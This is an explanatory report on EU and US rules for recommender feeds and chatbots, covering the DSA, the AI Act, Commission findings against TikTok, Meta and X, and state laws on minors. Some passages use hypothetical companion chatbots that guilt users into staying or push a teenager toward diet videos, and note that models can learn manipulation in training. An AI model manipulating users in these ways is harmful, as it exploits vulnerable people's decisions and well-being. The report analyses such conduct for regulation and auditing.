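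*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises the systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights; on civic debate, elections and public security; and on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. For all of these except illegal content, the list covers foreseeable as well as actual effects. A regulator therefore has to prove only that the company failed to examine a risk it should have foreseen or did too little about it, not that a feed made someone ill.

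The timing of a risk assessment is sometimes enough to raise a case. In 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing its risks. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU under a binding commitment.

Evidence about mitigation has to measure what the safeguard is supposed to change. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that TikTok's 2025 risk report fails to do this. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos that break no rules but may cause problems when someone watches many of them. But the report supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos removed for breaking the rules. Those figures don't show whether dispersion works, because TikTok could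 remove every forbidden video about self-harm and still show someone forty permitted videos about despair in one evening. Isola also objects that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the controls work.

TikTok may have better evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to that report, the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. Comparing that group's feeds with other users' feeds would show how much the changes reduced that exposure. Withholding them also raises an ethical concern, because the group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

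A feed can satisfy Article 38 and still be of little use. According to Szymielewicz, the feeds that don't use profiling are mostly chronological or popularity-based, no very large platform makes them the default, and many people who try one switch back. Platforms can then cite the low take-up as proof that people prefer ranking by engagement. Before accepting that inference, an auditor should check whether users could find the alternative and whether it was any good.

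An auditor who buys advertisements to test compliance with Article 26 can also use them to check the platform's advertisement archive, because the auditor knows what each entry should contain. In December 2025, TikTok settled a European Commission case about its archive by making binding commitments, including to show each advertisement in full and to update the archive within 24 hours.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

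On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service to face the EU's most stringent online safety rules. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

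From then on, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, publish reports, undergo a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to data. It must also keep an advertising archive. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that this duty comes shortly after OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe.

Articles 25 to 28 apply to online platforms, and a search engine is not automatically one. As a search engine, ChatGPT is therefore exempt from the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces, its rules on labelling and targeting advertisements, and its duty to explain ranking criteria. A regulator could still treat part of ChatGPT as a platform if that part publishes users' content. If ChatGPT manipulates people, OpenAI must treat this as a risk under Articles 34 and 35. The DSA does not prohibit such manipulation outright, but other laws may.

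Article 38 is also awkward because it names search engines, but the DSA defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses. If the duty does apply, a sensible way to meet it would be a search mode that ignores the user's earlier conversations and stored personal details. An auditor could ask the same questions from accounts with different histories, using several identical copies of each account, and compare the sources cited.

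It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess. This is the better reading, because otherwise OpenAI would have to assess the risks of an answer about a candidate when ChatGPT searched the web but not when the same model answered from its training, a difference users may not notice.

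A chatbot's category under the Digital Services Act can depend on where the company puts it. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

Even where the duties clearly apply, auditors will have to adapt their measurements. A newspaper that falls from third to eighth in a list of search results is still visible, but ChatGPT can leave it out of an answer entirely. To measure the risk to media pluralism, an auditor could count how often answers cite each outlet and compare this with how often it appears in ordinary search results for the same questions. To measure the risk to elections, an auditor would also need randomised trials like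 those researchers have already run with chatbots and voters, because the answer itself may persuade voters.

### Decisions and preliminary findings

The Commission normally requests information, opens an investigation, issues preliminary findings and then decides whether the company broke the law. If it decides the company did, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Preliminary findings are an accusation, which the company can answer after inspecting the Commission's file. Headlines often present them as a final decision. For example, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that Instagram and Facebook "violate" the DSA, when the Commission had reached only a preliminary view.

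| Date | Company | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Blue checkmark, advertising archive and researchers' access | Decision, with a fine of €120 million |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary |
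| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary |

The fine on X came from the Commission's first decision that a company had breached the DSA. X sold blue checkmarks to anyone willing to pay and presented the buyers as "verified" without meaningfully checking who they were, which the Commission judged deceptive under Article 25. X also left important information out of its advertising archive, such as what an advertisement contained and who had paid for it, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. Outsiders could observe all these failings without seeing the ranking algorithm. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. Such cases can take years. The retailer Zalando sued over its designation in June 2023 and lost in September 2025, and Peers reports that its appeal is still pending.

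**The findings on addictive design** concern how the whole app keeps people watching. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission objected that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought the screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It relied on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). The July finding against Meta covered the same four features.

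TikTok's other July case concerned teenagers who post videos. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission objected that minors could make their accounts public, and that TikTok could then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user.

**The "rabbit hole" finding** of 6 November covers the recommender in more depth. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. According to Martin, officials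 told reporters that they had not needed the exact algorithm.

The Commission concluded that TikTok had not properly analysed the risk and that its safeguards did not work. It found that dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The finding about "not interested" fits what Kaplan and colleagues found with their test accounts. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

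The strength of this evidence is hard to judge from the figure of 20,000 videos without knowing how many accounts were behind it. The Commission is keeping its specific test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. This is reasonable during an investigation, but it means outsiders cannot judge the tests. If the Commission reaches a final decision, it should publish at least the sample, the baseline and the error rates.

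The December case against Meta applies the same two articles to advertising. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements that produced billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged over its first four yearly assessments. Any auditor can repeat this check with little effort by comparing successive risk reports.

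### Are the terms too vague?

The DSA does not specify how much detail makes a parameter "main", or how much of a harm makes a risk "systemic", so companies largely decide what to disclose and how to grade their own risks. TikTok's report, for instance, gives a single set of ratings to a broad category covering extended use, repetitive content and social comparison, which makes it hard to tell how the company judged rabbit holes. Vague terms are also unfair to companies if they learn what the law required only when the Commission accuses them of breaking it. Fabbri proposes user controls that could be a starting point for standardising the transparency and control requirements.

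The case for flexible terms is that nobody could have written a complete list of dangerous content or relevant services when the EU adopted the DSA in 2022. A list of content would probably have missed diet videos that look harmless but do damage when shown repeatedly, and a list of services might have missed ChatGPT. Platforms could also evade precise rules more easily. If the law banned ranking by watch time, a platform could rank by how often people replay a video.

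This argument is much stronger for systemic risk than for main parameters, because regulators cannot foresee every harm but can specify what a useful explanation contains. The Commission could require platforms to list their ranking signals in order of influence, with a date and an example of how each signal affects a feed, and still leave them free to choose the signals. For systemic risk, it can keep the broad term and add guidance on particular harms. As Szymielewicz notes, its March 2024 guidelines on elections do this by suggesting measures such as showing posts less often when fact-checkers have found them false.

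Until such guidance covers the harm in question, auditors have to define it precisely themselves. A finding that a feed "creates a systemic risk to minors" is easier to dispute than a finding that accounts with a stated age of 15 received runs of ten or more videos about body image on most days, that the same pattern appeared in the company's own data, and that the company's safeguard made no difference.

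### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An auditor can use the proposal to anticipate duties but cannot find anyone in breach of it.

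The proposal would close some of the gaps in the DSA. Its ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces would cover every trader with an online interface, not only online platforms. Its limits on profiling minors, and on using sensitive data to target advertisements, would also extend beyond platforms. Both rules could therefore apply to ChatGPT. The ban on profiling would still apply only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor, and traders would not have to collect more data to find out.

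The most important change for recommender systems may be to the definition of a consumer's decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a "transactional decision". A regulator could then examine whether a feed distorts the decision to keep scrolling, even when the user buys nothing.

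The proposal also regulates addictive design. Shortly before its publication, Isola expected it to require controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on protecting children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

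The objection to the definition has some force, because people disagree about how much scrolling is "excessive". But a law can protect people from losing control of their time without diagnosing them with a disorder. An auditor could test for that loss of control by asking people how long they intend to spend on the app, randomly switching autoplay off for half of them, and comparing how far the two groups exceed their intended time.

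One rule in the KIDS Act would avoid the dispute over addiction. Martin reports that it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. An auditor could check compliance by inspecting the ranking system's inputs. But the word "solely" would leave a loophole, because a platform might comply by adding one other signal with almost no weight. The auditor would therefore have to change that signal and see whether the feed changes.

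## What the EU AI Act requires of recommender and persuasive systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns duties mostly by what an AI system does and what its maker intends it for, whereas the DSA assigns them by a service's type and size. A three-person start-up that sells a companion chatbot can therefore have duties under the Act that don't apply to the feed of a video app with 100 million users. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Others fall on the *deployer*, which uses the system professionally, as a political party does when it puts a campaign chatbot on its website.

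| System | Transparency duties (Article 50) | High-risk duties (Annex III, point 8(b)) |
|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | No | No, unless its purpose is to influence votes |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | No |
| General chatbot | Yes | Usually not, if it has safeguards for election questions |
| Campaign chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Voter advice application | If it converses or writes text | Yes |
| System that targets political advertisements | No, unless it also writes them | Yes |

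The bans in Article 5 can apply to any of these systems. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 now bans nine practices, by the count in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The first two, in force since February 2025, concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. A system breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if all of the following are true:

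- **Technique:** it uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion:** the aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **Decision:** the person decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
- **Harm:** this causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

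Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies regardless of the technique the system uses.

Few developers set out to manipulate anyone, but the word "purposefully" gives them only a limited defence. The Act's preamble makes clear that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques during training without anyone designing them in, which is the most likely way for a language model to become manipulative.

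"Significant harm" can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the same guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how effects accumulate, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The guidelines set no numerical threshold.

Suppose a video app shows a 15-year-old a long run of diet videos because she lingers on them, and she begins to starve herself. The company would argue that ranking by predicted watch time is not a manipulative technique under Article 5(1)(a). The guidelines partly support this argument, because they treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users have control over it. The argument is weaker if the controls don't work, as the Commission has provisionally found of TikTok's "not interested" button.

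Article 5(1)(b) fits the case better, because the girl's age is a listed vulnerability and the regulator does not have to identify a technique. One of the guidelines' examples is a game that tailors unpredictable rewards to each child to encourage compulsive play. The regulator would still have to connect the feed to her behaviour and the behaviour to the harm. The best evidence would be a company trial that withheld a safeguard from some teenagers and recorded how they fared. The DSA is the easier route against a very large platform because it does not require proof of harm.

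Suppose that whenever a lonely 40-year-old man says goodbye to a companion chatbot, it says it will be heartbroken, and he gradually gives up his friends to stay with it. Appeals to guilt are a recognisable manipulative technique, so Article 5(1)(a) is a plausible basis for a case. Article 5(1)(b) probably isn't, because the guidelines don't treat loneliness alone as a "specific social situation", since anyone can experience it. If the user were 15, both bans could apply.

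The harm is the hardest part to prove. The guidelines list companion apps that make people emotionally dependent as an example of serious harm, but a warm, human-like manner is not enough by itself to show such harm. An auditor could begin with simulated users who try to leave, and count how often the chatbot pressures them to stay. If the chatbot encourages a distressed user to cut off their family in only one conversation in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. The auditor would then need the provider's records to find out whether real users had similar conversations and what happened to those users.

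A system can breach either ban even if its average effect is small, because harm to one person can be enough. A regulator can also act before anyone is hurt, because the bans cover harm that is "reasonably likely". An auditor should therefore look for severe cases among the people most at risk, and not rely on the average effect in a trial.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this in practice.

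The notice must come no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating only that it "uses LLMs". One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where people may become attached to the system, as with AI companions, or where a misunderstanding could cause harm, as with financial or health advice. The system must also identify itself as AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused.

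Providers can omit the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. It applies the exception to a coding tool available only to professional developers, but not to a chatbot open to the general public if the users include children or other people who might not recognise it as AI.

An auditor can check most of this without internal access by opening a new account, recording the first screen and asking the chatbot in several languages whether it is human. They should repeat the question an hour into an emotional conversation and during role-play, when a chatbot is most likely to stay in character. For a companion chatbot, they should also record when reminders appear.

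Recommenders fall outside this duty because the guidelines treat interaction as a two-way exchange that is conversational or responsive. That boundary will become harder to draw as users give their feeds written instructions. If someone types "less politics" and the feed only reorders itself, the exclusion probably still applies. If an assistant answers, describes the feed and suggests new topics, it is an interactive system and needs a notice, even though the ranking system underneath does not.

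Systems that researchers develop and use solely for science are exempt. The guidelines' example is a study of whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human one. An undisclosed experiment like the one on Reddit might therefore comply with Article 50, but it would still have to meet data-protection law and ethical standards. The exemption may also protect academic auditors whose AI agents pose as users, though a commercial audit firm has a weaker claim to it.

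Even perfect compliance with the notice requirement would do little to limit persuasion, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in experiments. The notice does let people decide whether to talk to an AI and how far to trust it. A chatbot that discloses that it is an AI can still breach Article 5.

### Marking and labelling generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and to make available a way to detect the marks. Systems that only select or rank existing items are exempt, but if a platform's own AI writes a summary of the day's posts, the summary would normally need a mark. Source code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, do not need one.

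Marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. *Reliable* means that detection works under normal conditions, and *robust* means that it still works after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack. An auditor could generate 200 images and run the detector on the originals, on screenshots of them, and on 200 real photographs to measure false alarms. If the detector recognised 98% of the originals but only 45% of the screenshots, the marks would be reliable but not robust. The auditor would then have to ask whether available techniques could do better, because providers only have to do what is technically feasible.

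A platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks that identify AI-generated content, but a platform that removes them when users upload images does not breach Article 50. The stronger argument for requiring a very large platform to keep them is under Article 35 of the DSA, which lists the marking of deepfakes among the measures that can reduce systemic risks.

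**Deepfakes** are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. Under Article 50(4), deployers must label them visibly, with lighter rules for art, satire and fiction. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it for more than grammar and someone takes editorial responsibility.

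The labelling duty does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The guidelines expressly apply this exemption to individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media. An unlabelled deepfake in a feed therefore does not prove a breach. The auditor must first find out who made it and whether they were acting professionally, which is often impossible from outside. In many cases, the provider's machine-readable mark will be the only sign that the content is artificial.

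A code of practice on AI-generated content, published on 10 June 2026, offers one way to comply with Article 50(2) and (4). It generally requires several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, a briefing from the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and may have to compare their own measures with the code's. The code does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, so a chatbot provider cannot cite its signature as evidence that it meets that duty.

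The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines' content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until all translations were ready. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now includes them in the EU's other languages. An auditor should cite the version published there instead of the July draft.

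### When influencing votes makes a system high-risk

The Act allows high-risk systems but sets detailed requirements for them. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(b) of that list covers AI meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. This point excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software that schedules rallies.

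The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret voting behaviour broadly, so it includes whether people vote at all. It makes no difference whether a party, a company or a campaign group uses the system. The draft gives three examples of systems that qualify:

- a chatbot that a political actor uses to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy
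- a voter advice application that uses AI to match people's answers with parties' positions
- a system that decides who sees political advertisements, including a specialised recommender

A tool that only drafts slogans for party staff to review does not qualify, and neither does an election authority's chatbot that gives neutral information about polling stations.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider specifies, including in its advertising. A campaign chatbot is high-risk even if it persuades nobody. The experiment in which X's algorithm shifted political opinions would not make X's feed high-risk, because a general feed that changes how people vote is high-risk only if that is its purpose. An audit can measure a feed's influence precisely without establishing its purpose. Internal documents about why engineers changed the ranking would be more useful.

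According to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), the draft excludes general chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts. A chatbot without them could count as a voter advice tool. EPD wants the Commission to state this rule more clearly and to specify which safeguards are sufficient. It also wants recommenders to count as high-risk in their own right if a company has specifically tuned them to promote or suppress electoral content.

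Both requests are sensible. Refusing to answer "Who should I vote for?" is a weak safeguard if the chatbot still argues for one side when the user asks about tax policy. An auditor should also test indirect questions and compare how the chatbot treats different parties. The Commission expects to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs a minor task, such as checking the tone of text a person has already written. It cannot claim one for a system that profiles people, so most political advertising tools do not qualify.

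### What high-risk status requires

Articles 12 to 14 are the most useful to an auditor because they require evidence that other AI systems may never produce.

| Article | Duty | What it could mean for a campaign chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation | Records of which version was running, and when it malfunctioned or triggered a safeguard |
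| 13 | The provider tells deployers about the system's capabilities, limits, accuracy and foreseeable risks | A warning that the chatbot makes more false claims when a campaign instructs it to use more facts |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | A trained staff member who can switch the chatbot off when it invents a story about a rival |

These duties give voters less information than an auditor might expect. Article 13 covers what the provider tells the party but doesn't extend to what the party tells the public. Article 12 does not specify whether the logs must contain whole conversations. Without whole conversations, an investigator can't check what the chatbot told people, but storing them creates a record of people's political opinions, which EU data-protection law treats as sensitive. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a random sample of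 conversations with names removed, along with every conversation that triggered a safeguard.

Providers must also manage risks, document the system and register it in an EU database. For systems under point 8(b), the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, whereas the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit. Anyone who adapts a general chatbot for campaigning may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all these duties.

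None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. France's presidential election in spring 2027 will therefore take place before they apply. Systems on the market by December 2027 stay exempt until their providers significantly change the design. This exemption should matter less for chatbots than for most products, because developers often replace the underlying models.

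Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they gave more time but left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month). Until the others appear, an auditor preparing for December 2027 has to work from the general wording of the articles.

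### Parliament's dropped proposal on recommenders

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to have the AI Act classify as high-risk the recommenders that very large social media platforms use to suggest user-generated content. Parliament argued that these platforms could influence public debate and elections on an enormous scale, and that the Act's technical requirements would help them meet their DSA duties. In the talks that ended in December 2023, negotiators dropped recommenders from the high-risk list but kept the entry on influencing elections.

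The argument against the proposal was that it duplicated the DSA's systemic-risk duties. High-risk rules also suit a product with a defined purpose better than a feed whose ranking changes every week. But the DSA has no equivalent of the logging duty in Article 12, so a platform can give an auditor every log it has and still be unable to reconstruct what its feed showed teenagers six months earlier. Adding a logging duty to the DSA would fill this gap without imposing the rest of the high-risk rules.

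### Duties for the most capable models

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. If training such a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that it poses *systemic risk*, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires the model's provider to evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties apply to the models behind the leading chatbots, but not to a model that only predicts clicks, which is not general-purpose however large it is.

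The safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Article 55 itself does not mention manipulation. The code covers persuasion, deception or personalised targeting that strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

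The code also requires signatories to define measurable risk levels for each of the four risks, including at least one level that the model has not reached. By signing, OpenAI committed to assessing manipulation again, after dropping persuasion from its own framework. Anthropic and Google also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but must show that it does in another way.

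An auditor should ask a signatory which measurement defines its risk levels and how far the model is from the next level. Outsiders may not get an answer, because the full reports go to the Commission's AI Office and the code requires companies to publish summaries only in some circumstances. The code would also do little for the lonely man with the companion chatbot, because it covers mass manipulation and the manipulation of powerful people, while Article 5 can cover serious harm to one person.

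### Enforcers and fines

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

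Generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to begin marking their output. An auditor who found one of these systems producing unmarked images in October could not have reported a breach, but an auditor who found this now could.

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A companion app company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000 for manipulating its users, which may not deter it if it profits from keeping them attached. An order to withdraw the product would be a stronger deterrent.

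National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has also been solely responsible for most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, and for AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the responsible authority, so an outside auditor can submit findings without waiting for an official investigation.

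The closest precedents so far come from other laws. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for failings that included inadequate age checks. In January 2026, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over Grok, after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of others without their consent. The Commission also extended an existing investigation of X's recommender to cover the switch to a Grok-based system. From 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act bans AI systems that generate such images without reasonable safeguards.

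### A chatbot inside a platform

Suppose a very large video app adds a companion chatbot that talks to teenagers about what they watch and suggests more videos. Several rules would apply at once:

- Article 50 requires a notice that the companion is an AI, probably with reminders, and machine-readable marks on what it generates.
- Article 5 bans it from exploiting the users' age in ways likely to cause significant harm.
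- Article 55 applies to the developer of the underlying model if that model poses systemic risk.
- Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the platform to assess and reduce the companion's systemic risks, in some cases starting before launch.

If the companion pressures a girl to keep watching diet videos, the auditor should test the conversation and the feed together. The companion may answer every direct question about dieting properly while the recommender shows her more diet videos in response to each mention of the subject. An auditor who tested only the companion or only the feed could miss this.

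Under the amendment, the platform's DSA risk assessment, mitigation measures and yearly audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. The amendment also covers AI systems that are themselves very large search engines, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This saves companies from preparing two assessments of the same chatbot, but a superficial DSA audit could delay the discovery of a banned practice.

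Under the European Union's amendment, officials also need the company's consent to use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. A company could therefore refuse to let the AI Office use internal documents from a DSA investigation under Article 5, even if they proved that its AI companion exploits children. The AI Office would have to request the evidence again under its own powers. This restriction should not apply to evidence that an independent auditor has collected and published, so an auditor who finds a problem with a platform's chatbot should send the results to the enforcers of both laws.

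## Transparency duties in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so no federal law requires Instagram to publish a risk assessment or give researchers its data. Yet some of the most detailed evidence about Instagram's effects on teenagers has come from American courts, because people who sue a company can demand its internal documents. The British regulator can obtain much of the same evidence but usually has to keep it confidential. Chinese companies must register their recommendation algorithms with the state, but the public sees only a summary.

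### State laws on feeds for minors

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalised from past behaviour, unless a parent consents. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), the law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and requires platforms to assess by 2027 whether each user is a minor. A newer California law, AB 1709, bars platforms from offering certain addictive features to under-16s, as Winecoff describes in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice, What Can Policymakers Learn* (2026).

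New York's SAFE for Kids Act also restricts personalised feeds for minors. Under the state's final rules, large platforms may not send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. and must use third-party systems to check ages (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). In late November, Alajaji expected the rules in New York and California to start in January 2027 (*New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, 2026).

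These laws give an auditor a clearer criterion than "systemic risk" does. New Yorkers will have to prove they are adults to keep a personalised feed, so an account that has not proved its age should get the restricted feed. If matched accounts without proof of age receive consistently different feeds after watching different videos, the platform is probably still using behaviour to choose what to show. Checking how often the age test fails would be harder, because it requires real people of known ages.

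The laws require much less disclosure. SB 976 requires platforms to publish yearly figures on how many minors use them and how many have a parent's consent for a personalised feed. But in December 2024, federal judge Edward Davila blocked this requirement in a case brought by the trade association NetChoice. Davila saw no reason to think publishing the numbers would reduce children's use of social media.

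### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, which makes transparency laws vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against another California law, AB 587, which required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought these reports would force companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish plain numbers should be easier to defend, but Davila's ruling shows that it can also fail in court.

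Restrictions on the feed itself have done better in court so far. On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila rejected a request by Meta, TikTok and YouTube to block key parts of California's SB 976. According to Stanciuc, Davila accepted that content moderation can be expressive but called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

The distinction between moderation and personalisation is less clear than the ruling suggests. A model calculates how likely a teenager is to watch a cat video, but the platform chooses how much weight a view gets in the ranking. The companies could cite that choice as evidence that they exercise judgement. California could answer that a weight chosen only to keep people scrolling is hard to describe as a message.

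The companies have appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, separately objects in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive other users' speech. That objection could succeed even if Davila is right that a platform expresses nothing through its feed.

### Companion chatbots

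California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also repeat the disclosure and suggest a break every three hours. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours for users of any age. An auditor can test compliance with both laws by keeping a conversation going for more than three hours.

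Both states require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but only California requires them to publish it. From July 2027, California's law will also require operators to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data.

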